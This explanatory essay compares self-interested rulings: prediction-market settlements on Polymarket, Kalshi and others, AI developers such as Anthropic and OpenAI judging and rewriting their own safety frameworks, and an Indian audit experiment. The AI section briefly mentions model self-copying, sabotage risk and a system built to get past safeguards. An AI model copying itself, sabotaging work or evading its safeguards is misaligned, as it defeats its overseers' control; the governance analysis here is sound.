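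Polymarket's Protocol V2, a new version of its trading software, gives staff more control. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) examined the software that connects it to UMA. UMA's staff open each request for a ruling and choose the bond and the length of the dispute window, and only an approved account can finalise the result. The software keeps a permanent record of every clarification Polymarket issues, which makes it easier to prove when a rule changed. But Polymarket can still issue a clarification after people have bet, and OpenZeppelin assumed that voters would apply it immediately.

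The audit also mentions that a Polymarket administrator can settle a contract by a separate route. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* had found a similar emergency power in some older contracts. Polymarket could use such a power to protect traders from a corrupt vote or to overrule an honest one. The software sets no limit on how long a dispute can remain unsettled.

Neither change bars people from voting on results they have bet on, and V2 still sends disputes to token holders. In early December 2026, a contract about wallets attributed to Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, entered final review after traders challenged two "Yes" proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

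Polymarket settles some bets on prices automatically, without voters, using data from a company called Chainlink. Traders found a way to interfere with those too. Researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University studied about 16,000 five-minute bitcoin contracts and found bursts of buying or selling on the Binance exchange just before they settled. The researchers estimated that these bursts shifted about $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones over two months, according to CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026). Polymarket now says these contracts settle on an average price over a period, which a last-second trade can move much less.

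Polymarket's separate American exchange, through which the company returned to the US market at the end of 2025, makes the clearest break with token voting because it doesn't use UMA. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, oversees the exchange, which has hired former federal investigators and compliance and surveillance staff from other financial companies, according to ABC News' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026). Polymarket's rival Kalshi also makes the final ruling itself.

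## Is a ruling by the platform's own staff any better?

Kalshi's staff decide who has won on its exchange, and the company forbids them to trade there. This removes the conflict of interest that Devor found among UMA's voters, but it leaves traders dependent on the company that wrote the contract.

### How Kalshi rules

Each Kalshi contract names a settlement source. When the contract expires, an internal markets team makes the final decision, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. Traders can send a "Request to Settle", which the team treats as a suggestion. Settlement takes from one hour to more than twelve, depending mainly on when the data arrive, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*.

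Harder cases can go to an Outcome Review Committee. Under the rulebook Kalshi (2025) issued in January 2025, the committee has three members, and at least two must be "public directors", meaning board members with no material tie to the company. The board itself decides who qualifies, and a public director may still earn up to $100,000 a year from Kalshi for legal, accounting or consulting work. Members may not vote on a matter in which they have an interest. They have 24 hours to rule, and their decision is final.

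Only Kalshi can start such a review, and only before it pays out. After that, a trader's claims against Kalshi go to binding arbitration under the rulebook, where the trader must generally show that the company was grossly negligent, reckless or fraudulent, not just mistaken.

Kalshi can also change a contract after trading has begun. If a settlement source becomes unavailable or "undergoes significant modifications", Kalshi may choose another. That power would cover a change in Arena's scoring method, while Polymarket's fallback clause does not. But Kalshi would decide whether the change was significant and what to use instead.

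The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) can stop Kalshi from changing its rules retroactively. On 12 July 2026, Kalshi's *DCM Notice of Market Emergency and Emergency Rule Filing* (2026) announced an emergency rule that affected trades already made. The CFTC (2026) suspended the rule that month and ordered Kalshi to fulfil the trades "in accordance with its normal practices". No outside body stopped a retroactive change for traders in Polymarket's Strategy contract before the vote ended. The CFTC was judging a rule change, not the outcome of a bet, so the Kalshi case doesn't show that it would correct a wrong ruling.

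### The Khamenei contract

In January 2026 Kalshi listed a contract called "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" Under the contract's terms, as quoted by InGame, Kalshi would pay both sides according to the last traded price before Khamenei's death if he left office solely because he died. On 28 February reports emerged that he had been killed. Many traders expected "Yes" to pay $1, and Kalshi let trading continue for a time before it halted the contract and applied the clause.

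Suppose the last price before the death was 40 cents. Someone who had bought 1,000 "Yes" shares at 30 cents would receive $400, a profit of $100 instead of the $700 they expected. Someone who bought 1,000 shares at 90 cents after the first reports would also receive $400, a loss of $500.

Kalshi refunded losses like the second trader's. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said on 1 March that it had reimbursed all fees and net losses, so that no trader lost money (Breen, *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*). Some traders disputed this and posted records of their losses. InGame put the cost to Kalshi at $2.2 million. Even a full refund of losses would have given nothing extra to the first trader, who bet on Khamenei's departure before the news.

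Mansour also said the death clause had been in the published rules from the start, and Breen found it in the contract's filing with the CFTC. The clause is meant to stop people from profiting from a death, which is reasonable. US law lets the CFTC prohibit contracts that involve assassination or war.

But it also changed what the price meant. Let *a* be the probability that Khamenei would leave office alive before the deadline, and *d* the probability that he would die in office first. If a death pays the last price, and that price is close to the fair value V, then

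V = a + dV, so V = a / (1 − d)

If Khamenei had a 5 per cent chance of leaving power alive and a 20 per cent chance of dying, a share was worth about 6 cents. Anyone who relied on the title would have valued it at 25 cents. Even if every trader had read the terms, a newspaper reader who took the price as the chance that he would lose power could have been badly misled.

Traders have brought a class action. In their complaint, quoted in Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets*, they argue that death was the most likely way for an 85-year-old autocrat to leave office and that Kalshi knew it. They accuse Kalshi of using the clause to avoid paying customers. That accusation has a weakness, because traders put up all the money themselves and each pair of "Yes" and "No" shares pays out $1 in total. Whatever the "Yes" holders did not receive went to the "No" holders.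 Kalshi's description of the contract is easier to criticise. InGame reported that Kalshi issued conflicting "clarifications", and the law firm Lieff Cabraser says in *Kalshi “Khamenei Out” Investigation* that Kalshi kept promoting the contract after the death was widely reported.

On 2 March Kalshi filed a general rule on deaths, to take effect on 17 March. According to Prediction Desk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print*, contracts would normally settle at the last price before the death, but Kalshi could go back to an earlier price, from before traders knew of or "reasonably anticipated" the circumstances that caused it. One default rule is easier to learn than a different clause in each contract, but the extra discretion could be worth a lot of money. The complaint says people widely anticipated a war while American warships gathered near Iran. Under the new rule, Kalshi might therefore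 have had several weeks of prices to choose from.

Other platforms reached different results from the same event. Gemini asked whether Khamenei would remain leader and settled on "No", while PredictIt asked whether he would vacate his office by May and settled on "Yes". Neither treated death as a special case. Polymarket's contract, which had more than $115 million of trading, also counted death as leaving office, but its traders argued over whether credible reports had confirmed his death before the 28 February deadline. They were still waiting to be paid on 3 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026).

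### The missile that nobody confirmed

In the dispute over Khamenei, a contract's title conflicted with its terms. Twenty years earlier, traders on Intrade, an Irish exchange that closed in 2013, had argued about whether a contract's terms referred to an event or to an official statement about it. The contract, also offered on Intrade's sister site TradeSports, was on whether North Korea would launch a test missile that left the country's airspace by 31 July 2006. North Korea launched seven missiles on 4 July, and the US Department of Defense said they had landed in the Sea of Japan.

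A trader's letter in National Review quotes the terms, which named the department as the source for confirming both that the missile had launched and that it had left North Korean airspace. The department had never explicitly confirmed that the missile left the airspace. According to the letter, the president's national security adviser had said it did, but he did not work for the department. On 17 July the exchange announced that it had asked the department directly, had received no confirmation and would not use "third party non-verifiable confirmations". It eventually paid "Yes" holders nothing.

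The contract was trading at 33.5 out of 100 when the trader wrote, although hardly anyone doubted that the missiles had been launched. Fortnow (2006) concluded in *A Predictions Markets Mess* that such contracts no longer predicted whether a launch would occur, "just whether the DoD would acknowledge it".

The exchange had a serious reason to follow the letter of the contract. People had sold "Yes" shares after the launch because they had read the clause and doubted that the confirmation would come. A participant in the online discussion *north korean contract*, begun by james (2006), pointed out that paying "Yes" would have brought complaints from everyone on the other side. An operator that departs from its terms whenever the result looks silly can also favour someone more easily.

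Peter (2006), in *Tradesports Claim Definition*, thought the exchange should have paid both sides. He argued that the exchange could have avoided the confusion by stating whether people were betting on the department's confirmation or on what the missiles did, using the department's statements only to settle doubts in the second case. Paying both sides would have cost the exchange money, giving it a reason to write more clearly. But Chris Hibbert, whose post Peter was answering, warned that it would encourage investors to protest many more close calls. Kalshi's refunds in 2026 were a cheaper version of Peter's remedy, since they covered losses but not the winnings that "Yes" holders had expected.

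Tying a contract to a named source can make the ruling predictable but still wrong. Kalshi's staff also followed the letter of a contract over its evident meaning when they ruled on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. The terms called for a figure from a major news source. The New York Times published one within minutes, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi paid on the first figure, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. The same post describes a Polymarket contract on the capture of a Ukrainian town that relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. Someone at the institute briefly marked the town as captured when it wasn't, and the contract settled on "Yes".

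### When has AI become "general"?

People disagree about what "general AI" means. Metaculus opened a question in 2020 about when a "weakly general" AI system would be publicly known, and tried to avoid that argument by defining the term with four tests. A single system had to pass a text-based Turing test, answer 90 per cent of a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns, score as well as the top quarter of students on the maths section of the SAT, and learn to explore every room of the first level of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

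The question's detailed criteria were hard to apply. They called for a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. They also required the system's training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams. This was meant to rule out memorisation, but models now learn from so much of the internet that an outsider can hardly check it. GPT-4 passed the required maths score in 2023, and forecasters argued about whether such a model could count. A strict reading could keep the question open after AI had become far more capable than its author imagined, but a loose one would change what earlier forecasters had been predicting.

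Metaculus leaves these decisions to its staff and moderators. Forecasters raise objections in the public comments under a question, and administrators can clarify the wording, correct a ruling or cancel the question. Metaculus marks a question "ambiguous" when the facts are unclear and "annulled" when the question itself is faulty, as with its question on FrontierMath Tier 4. In both cases nobody gains or loses points. Public argument makes it easier to see the reasons for a ruling, but the moderator still has to decide whether to follow the question's wording or what its author probably meant.

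### A bettor who judged his own bet

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ruled on his own bet and had to retract the ruling. In June 2022 he bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI image generators would be able to follow complicated descriptions by June 2025. They chose five prompts, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its beak. A generator would get ten attempts at each prompt, and Alexander would win if at least one image was correct in every detail for three of the five.

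Three months later he announced that he had already won it with Google's Imagen. Imagen did not draw people, so the images showed robots instead. Many readers objected that the images still had mistakes, and workers at the data-labelling company Surge AI judged that the model had not met the terms. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

In 2025 Alexander declared victory again, based on pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o. This time Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI who was judging the bet, agreed with him. Nothing suggests that Alexander cheated in 2022, and he published the images, so readers could catch the mistake. But he had a reason to accept a doubtful picture, and the terms, though precise, didn't say who would apply them. Embarrassment was enough to correct him over a $100 bet, but someone with a larger stake and no public audience might have kept the money.

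### Manifold makes its currency worth less

Manifold reduced the value of its users' forecasts without changing any ruling. Users could turn 100 mana, the site's play money, into a $1 donation to charity. In April 2024 Manifold announced that the same donation would take 1,000 mana from May. Users objected that they had bought or earned mana at the old value, and that much of it was tied up in bets that would not settle for years.

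Suppose a user held 10,000 "Yes" shares in a long-term question, priced at 80 per cent. If the user could sell them at that price before the change, the 8,000 mana would pay for an $80 donation. If the user waited and the question resolved "Yes", the 10,000 mana would pay for only $10. Anyone who mainly wanted to donate therefore had a reason to sell every share priced above a tenth of its final payout, even if they were certain of the answer. Such sales can push prices away from what people believe.

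The change left users' relative wealth in mana intact, so it mattered little to those who played for rank. Manifold could also reasonably limit payouts on a currency it gave new users for free. But for people who had placed long-term bets with donations in mind, the change was retroactive. GitHub's promise to pay the old bounty for old reports suggests a fairer method. Manifold could have honoured the old rate for mana already committed to open bets, although that would have cost more.

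### Staff rulings and token votes compared

| | Kalshi's staff | UMA's token holders |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually within a day; a committee review must finish in 24 hours | Two hours if nobody objects; four to six days if a dispute goes to a vote |
| Expertise | Employees who rule on many similar contracts | Uneven, since holders lose tokens if they skip questions they know little about |
| Accountability | A named company under a federal regulator, but no right to a review | Mostly anonymous voters, but any trader who posts a bond can dispute a proposal |
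| Conflict of interest | Employees may not trade, but an affiliated company may | Voters may bet on the outcome |

The main gap in Kalshi's protection against self-dealing is its affiliate, which is owned by the same holding company and trades on the exchange for profit. Kalshi's rules require the affiliate to operate separately and without inside information, though the two may share directors. Kalshi discloses trades only in anonymous or combined form, so the public can't check whether the affiliate gained from a disputed ruling. Journalists were able to find conflicts of interest among UMA's voters because the votes and bets are on a public blockchain. The lack of similar findings about Kalshi is therefore weak evidence that it has fewer conflicts, although its ban on trading by staff is a real advantage.

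Nobody seems to have measured which system gets more rulings wrong. In "Mantic Monday", Alexander judges that nearly all the notable disputes arose from ambiguous rules and that only the vote on the Ukraine minerals deal was a true breakdown, but this is one informed reader's view of a few famous cases. Polymarket's figure of 0.21 per cent is the share of contracts that went to a vote, not the share settled wrongly, and it depends heavily on what counts as a contract. Alexander estimates that Polymarket settles about a thousand a month and Kalshi nearer five thousand. The 354 votes in March 2026 would be 35 per cent of a thousand contracts, but 0.21 per cent of about 170,000. The larger number presumably includes many automatic bets, such as those on five-minute moves in bitcoin, that hardly ever need judgement.

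Errors may also be too rare for a simple count to show which system makes fewer. If one system got 1 ruling in 1,000 wrong and the other 2 in 1,000, a researcher would need to check roughly 23,000 rulings from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A more practical test would be to take the disputed contracts from both platforms, hide the original rulings, and ask people with no bets on the contracts to decide them again. This would require Kalshi to disclose which of its rulings traders had challenged.

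## What happens when an AI developer rules on its own safety limits and can rewrite them?

Unlike Kalshi's staff, who rule on other people's bets, an AI developer with a safety framework rules on itself. It sets the threshold, tests its own model, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and can amend the framework afterwards. A California law requires large developers to publish a framework, but the developers still choose what goes in it. The people who rely on these rulings include everyone a wrong one would harm, and few of them will ever read the framework.

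### How Anthropic ruled on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the 2023 framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The safeguards were grouped into "AI Safety Levels", with ASL-2 as the baseline and ASL-3 as a stricter level.

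A model would cross one threshold for ASL-3 by significantly helping people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also had to apply ASL-3 if it had not yet established that a model was far enough below that threshold, according to its *Activating ASL3 protections*.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company applied this rule. Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be safely below the threshold, but the model had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, so the company began preparing ASL-3 safeguards for the next model. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tasks, and some outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried.

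Anthropic still couldn't tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, so in May 2025 it released the model under ASL-3 as a precaution. It ruled that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4, and that Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, was not close enough to the threshold to need ASL-3. The new safeguards included AI classifiers that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers, and a requirement that two people authorise certain sensitive actions. They used extra computing power and blocked some harmless requests. Anthropic had ruled against its own short-term interest, although it reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

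### Changes before the rules took effect

Anthropic narrowed these safeguards eight days before announcing them. ASL-3 security is supposed to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The old standard made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The 14 May version extended this exception to all "sophisticated insiders" and all insiders compromised by a state. On its version-history page, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote.

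Anthropic argued that the weapons threshold was about large numbers of people gaining access to a model without effective safeguards. It said this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. Critics replied that the exception might cover a large share of technical staff, since it applied to anyone with access to systems that process the model's weights. They also pointed out that outside hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account.

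The critics also suspected that Anthropic had changed the old standard because the company had failed to meet it. Temporary controls could have kept Anthropic in compliance, and there is no public evidence of a breach. But an outsider couldn't tell whether Anthropic had corrected an overly broad rule or lowered the standard to match the security it had managed to build.

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released Opus 4 without meeting the original promise. Anthropic said in the policy's changelog that it made the change because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, but the summary on its version-history page does not mention the dropped promise.

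Anthropic had also relaxed the policy in October 2024. The old version required tests every three months, and Anthropic had finished one round three days late. The new version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic disclosed the missed deadline itself and said that testing so often had left too little time to test well. Under the new version, a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently would also trigger more tests instead of ASL-3. The post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that Anthropic had replaced that ASL-3 trigger with a much more dangerous ability, doing AI research.

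### The end of the unilateral pause

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy that contained the threshold. The current version has no entry-level threshold, although it covers some of the same danger in a separate category for AI systems with the opportunity to commit sabotage.

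The rewrite also removed the promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to stop development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company now separates the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

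Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and laboratory studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Governments had also been slow to act. Finally, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone, and the research organisation RAND had described its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

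Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also doubted that a pause would do any good. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* quotes him as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most powerful models, and the careful one will lose its influence over how the industry develops.

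The blogger Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" A promise that lapses when rivals behave badly gives the least protection when the danger is greatest. But the old promise was already weaker than many people believed, because Anthropic could always revise the policy.

Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay a highly capable model. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which some developers are careless. That gap matters because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart,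 according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### Who rules at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board.

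The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. The trust can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers, but the policy gives it no general power to reverse a ruling. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

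Anthropic also grades its own progress towards a set of public, non-binding goals. One goal was to build a system that finds ways past the company's biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all its bounty programme's participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks this as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. The comparison used bounties that Anthropic had run between April and September, so the company judged both its own system and the reports it was compared against.

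### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic ruled that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Under the policy, Anthropic meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

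Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold improvement a year, so doubling the rate would give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year.

Anthropic had clarified the definition twice since February. In April it specified that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough, since twice as much research effort may produce less than twice the progress. In July it specified that AI must accelerate overall progress, not just offset a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, but AI tools keep it at the old pace, the threshold is not met, even though AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been. Both changes excluded readings under which Anthropic would have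 reached the threshold sooner, and both fit its stated aim of identifying the start of dramatic self-improvement. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the documents for Anthropic's stock-market listing, in which the company made the declaration. On 26 October, Anthropic said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. On 9 November, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Both of these last two statements can be true, because the 9 November statement concerned only that model.

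Ruling on expectations can help a company act in time, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research that caused it has taken place. METR had calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress was already 1.97 times as fast as normal, just short of double. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the ruling, or said which models it has in mind.

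Anthropic's financial interest could have pushed the ruling either way. A company about to sell shares may want to tell investors that its research is speeding up. It also risks a lawsuit if it omits something important. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors learned of the ruling through a legal filing before most other relying parties did.

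The ruling did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan at this threshold includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, and outside review of its Risk Reports. The policy firmly requires outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold. It isn't clear whether a ruling about expected models counts as such a conclusion. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so an Anthropic employee would again decide.

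### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

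These conditions are stricter than a simple right to copy a careless competitor, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If several frameworks contained a similar clause, one developer's careless release could also give all the others a reason to lower their standards, even if each remained somewhat safer than that developer.

Under the 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff examines the evidence and recommends a decision. The chief executive or their appointee then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. This gives OpenAI a clearer internal way to overrule management than Anthropic's policy provides, though everyone involved belongs to the company or its board.

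OpenAI's 2026 rewrite, which *Managing frontier AI risk* described in November, introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The rewrite requires one review before staff start using a research model and another before release. Staff who want to proceed must therefore present evidence of safety, not just a lack of evidence of danger. This is an improvement if reviewers can reject a weak case when a launch depends on it.

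### Who decides when OpenAI has reached AGI?

Under earlier agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its largest investors, OpenAI's board decided when the company had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI, so the board could in effect have limited those rights by ruling that OpenAI had achieved it.

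In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel did so, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 regardless. News reports put the revenue share at 20 per cent.

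OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to resist. An independent panel is a sensible way to settle that conflict, but in their announcement the companies did not name its members or explain how they would be chosen.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed the main financial reason to fight over the ruling. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 regardless of its technical progress, subject to a cap on the total, so their end date no longer depends on a panel. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

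Microsoft could insist on these changes because it was a party to the contract and had something OpenAI wanted. People who might be harmed by a dangerous model have no comparable power to negotiate when a developer writes its safety framework.

### Is self-ruling better than the alternatives?

The developer knows things that an outsider would take months to learn. It can watch a model during training and act on the results the same day, as Anthropic did when it prepared safeguards for Opus 4 before it was sure they were needed. Developers may also be willing to adopt rules voluntarily only if they keep control of them. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced broadly similar frameworks within months of its own.

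In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become more interested in the same practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this can work but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also argues that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence encourages its rivals to race too.

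Anthropic's recent conduct offers some support for letting a developer rule on its own limits. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. The company also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models. These steps sacrifice time in a close race, and they show that the company can slow down alone to some extent. But Anthropic chose the length of each delay and can end them when it likes.

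The history of Anthropic's policy is less reassuring. The company relaxed its testing schedule after missing a deadline, its security standard just before applying it, and its promise to pause as it became hard to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold. The timing doesn't prove bad faith, because people often discover that a rule is badly written only when they have to use it. Anthropic has also tightened some rules, for example by giving the trust a say over outside reviewers and requiring itself to disclose redactions. But the tighter rules mostly concern who sees and reviews its decisions, while several of the relaxations reduced what it must do before it trains or releases a model.

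A developer could reduce the suspicion by applying the old rules to any model already in testing, much as GitHub paid the old rates for bug reports it had already received. Anthropic's policy goes further by recommending that, across the industry, third parties ultimately decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

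## Do auditors paid by the firms they audit tell the truth?

Anthropic recommends that third parties judge developers' safety cases, which raises the question of who would choose and pay those third parties. In most audit markets, the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor, and it can hire a different one the next year. The best evidence on how this affects auditors' honesty comes from factories in western India, where researchers repeated the auditors' measurements and compared the results.

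### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant hired a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. The regulator could withdraw accreditation from auditors who filed false reports, and no auditor could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and plants paid an average of about 24,000 per audit, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

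Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in 2009 and 2010 with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned about half to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

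Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had not been told to expect it. The re-checks found these results:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit (75 to 100 per cent of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks of the same plants that fell in that range | 19% | 14% |
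| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but re-checks found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing numbers that would pass without attracting attention. The new system cut false "compliant" readings by about 80 per cent, although particle readings still clustered below the limit more than they should have.

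Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The new system is therefore unlikely to have worked only by attracting more honest auditors, since the same firms reported more truthfully when they had less financial incentive to lie.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28 per cent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

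The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent when a plant was only slightly over. An honest audit therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up and the others a much weaker one.

Duflo and colleagues tested all the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Auditors also seemed to report more accurately soon after they faced a re-check at an old-system plant. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the effect might weaken if auditors began to collude with the people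 checking them.

Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the plant nor an official can choose a lenient one. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment but leave the size and payment of audit fees to later guidelines. Random assignment removes less of the conflict of interest if the plant can still negotiate the fee.

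### When does a false report pay?

A simple model shows why the parts of the Gujarat reform might work better together. Let V be the value to the auditor of keeping the client, p the chance that someone detects a false report, and L the auditor's loss if that happens. Suppose the client will leave after an honest report and stay after a false one. Lying then pays if

V > p × L

Suppose a plant brings the auditor a profit of 10,000 rupees a year for three years, so V is 30,000. Losing accreditation would cost the auditor 500,000 rupees, but the chance of detection is 2 per cent. The expected penalty is therefore 10,000 rupees, and a false report leaves the auditor 20,000 rupees better off. If re-checks raise the chance of detection to 20 per cent, the expected penalty rises to 100,000 rupees, which is more than the auditor earns from the plant.

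| Part of the reform | Term it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Lowers V | The plant can't reward a lenient auditor with more work or dismiss an honest one |
| Fixed pay from a central pool | Lowers V and may raise L | The fee doesn't depend on the result, and a well-paid auditor has more to lose |
| Independent re-checks | Raises p | Someone else measures the same pollutants soon afterwards |
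| Bonus for accuracy | Raises L | The least accurate auditors earn up to 17,500 rupees less per audit |

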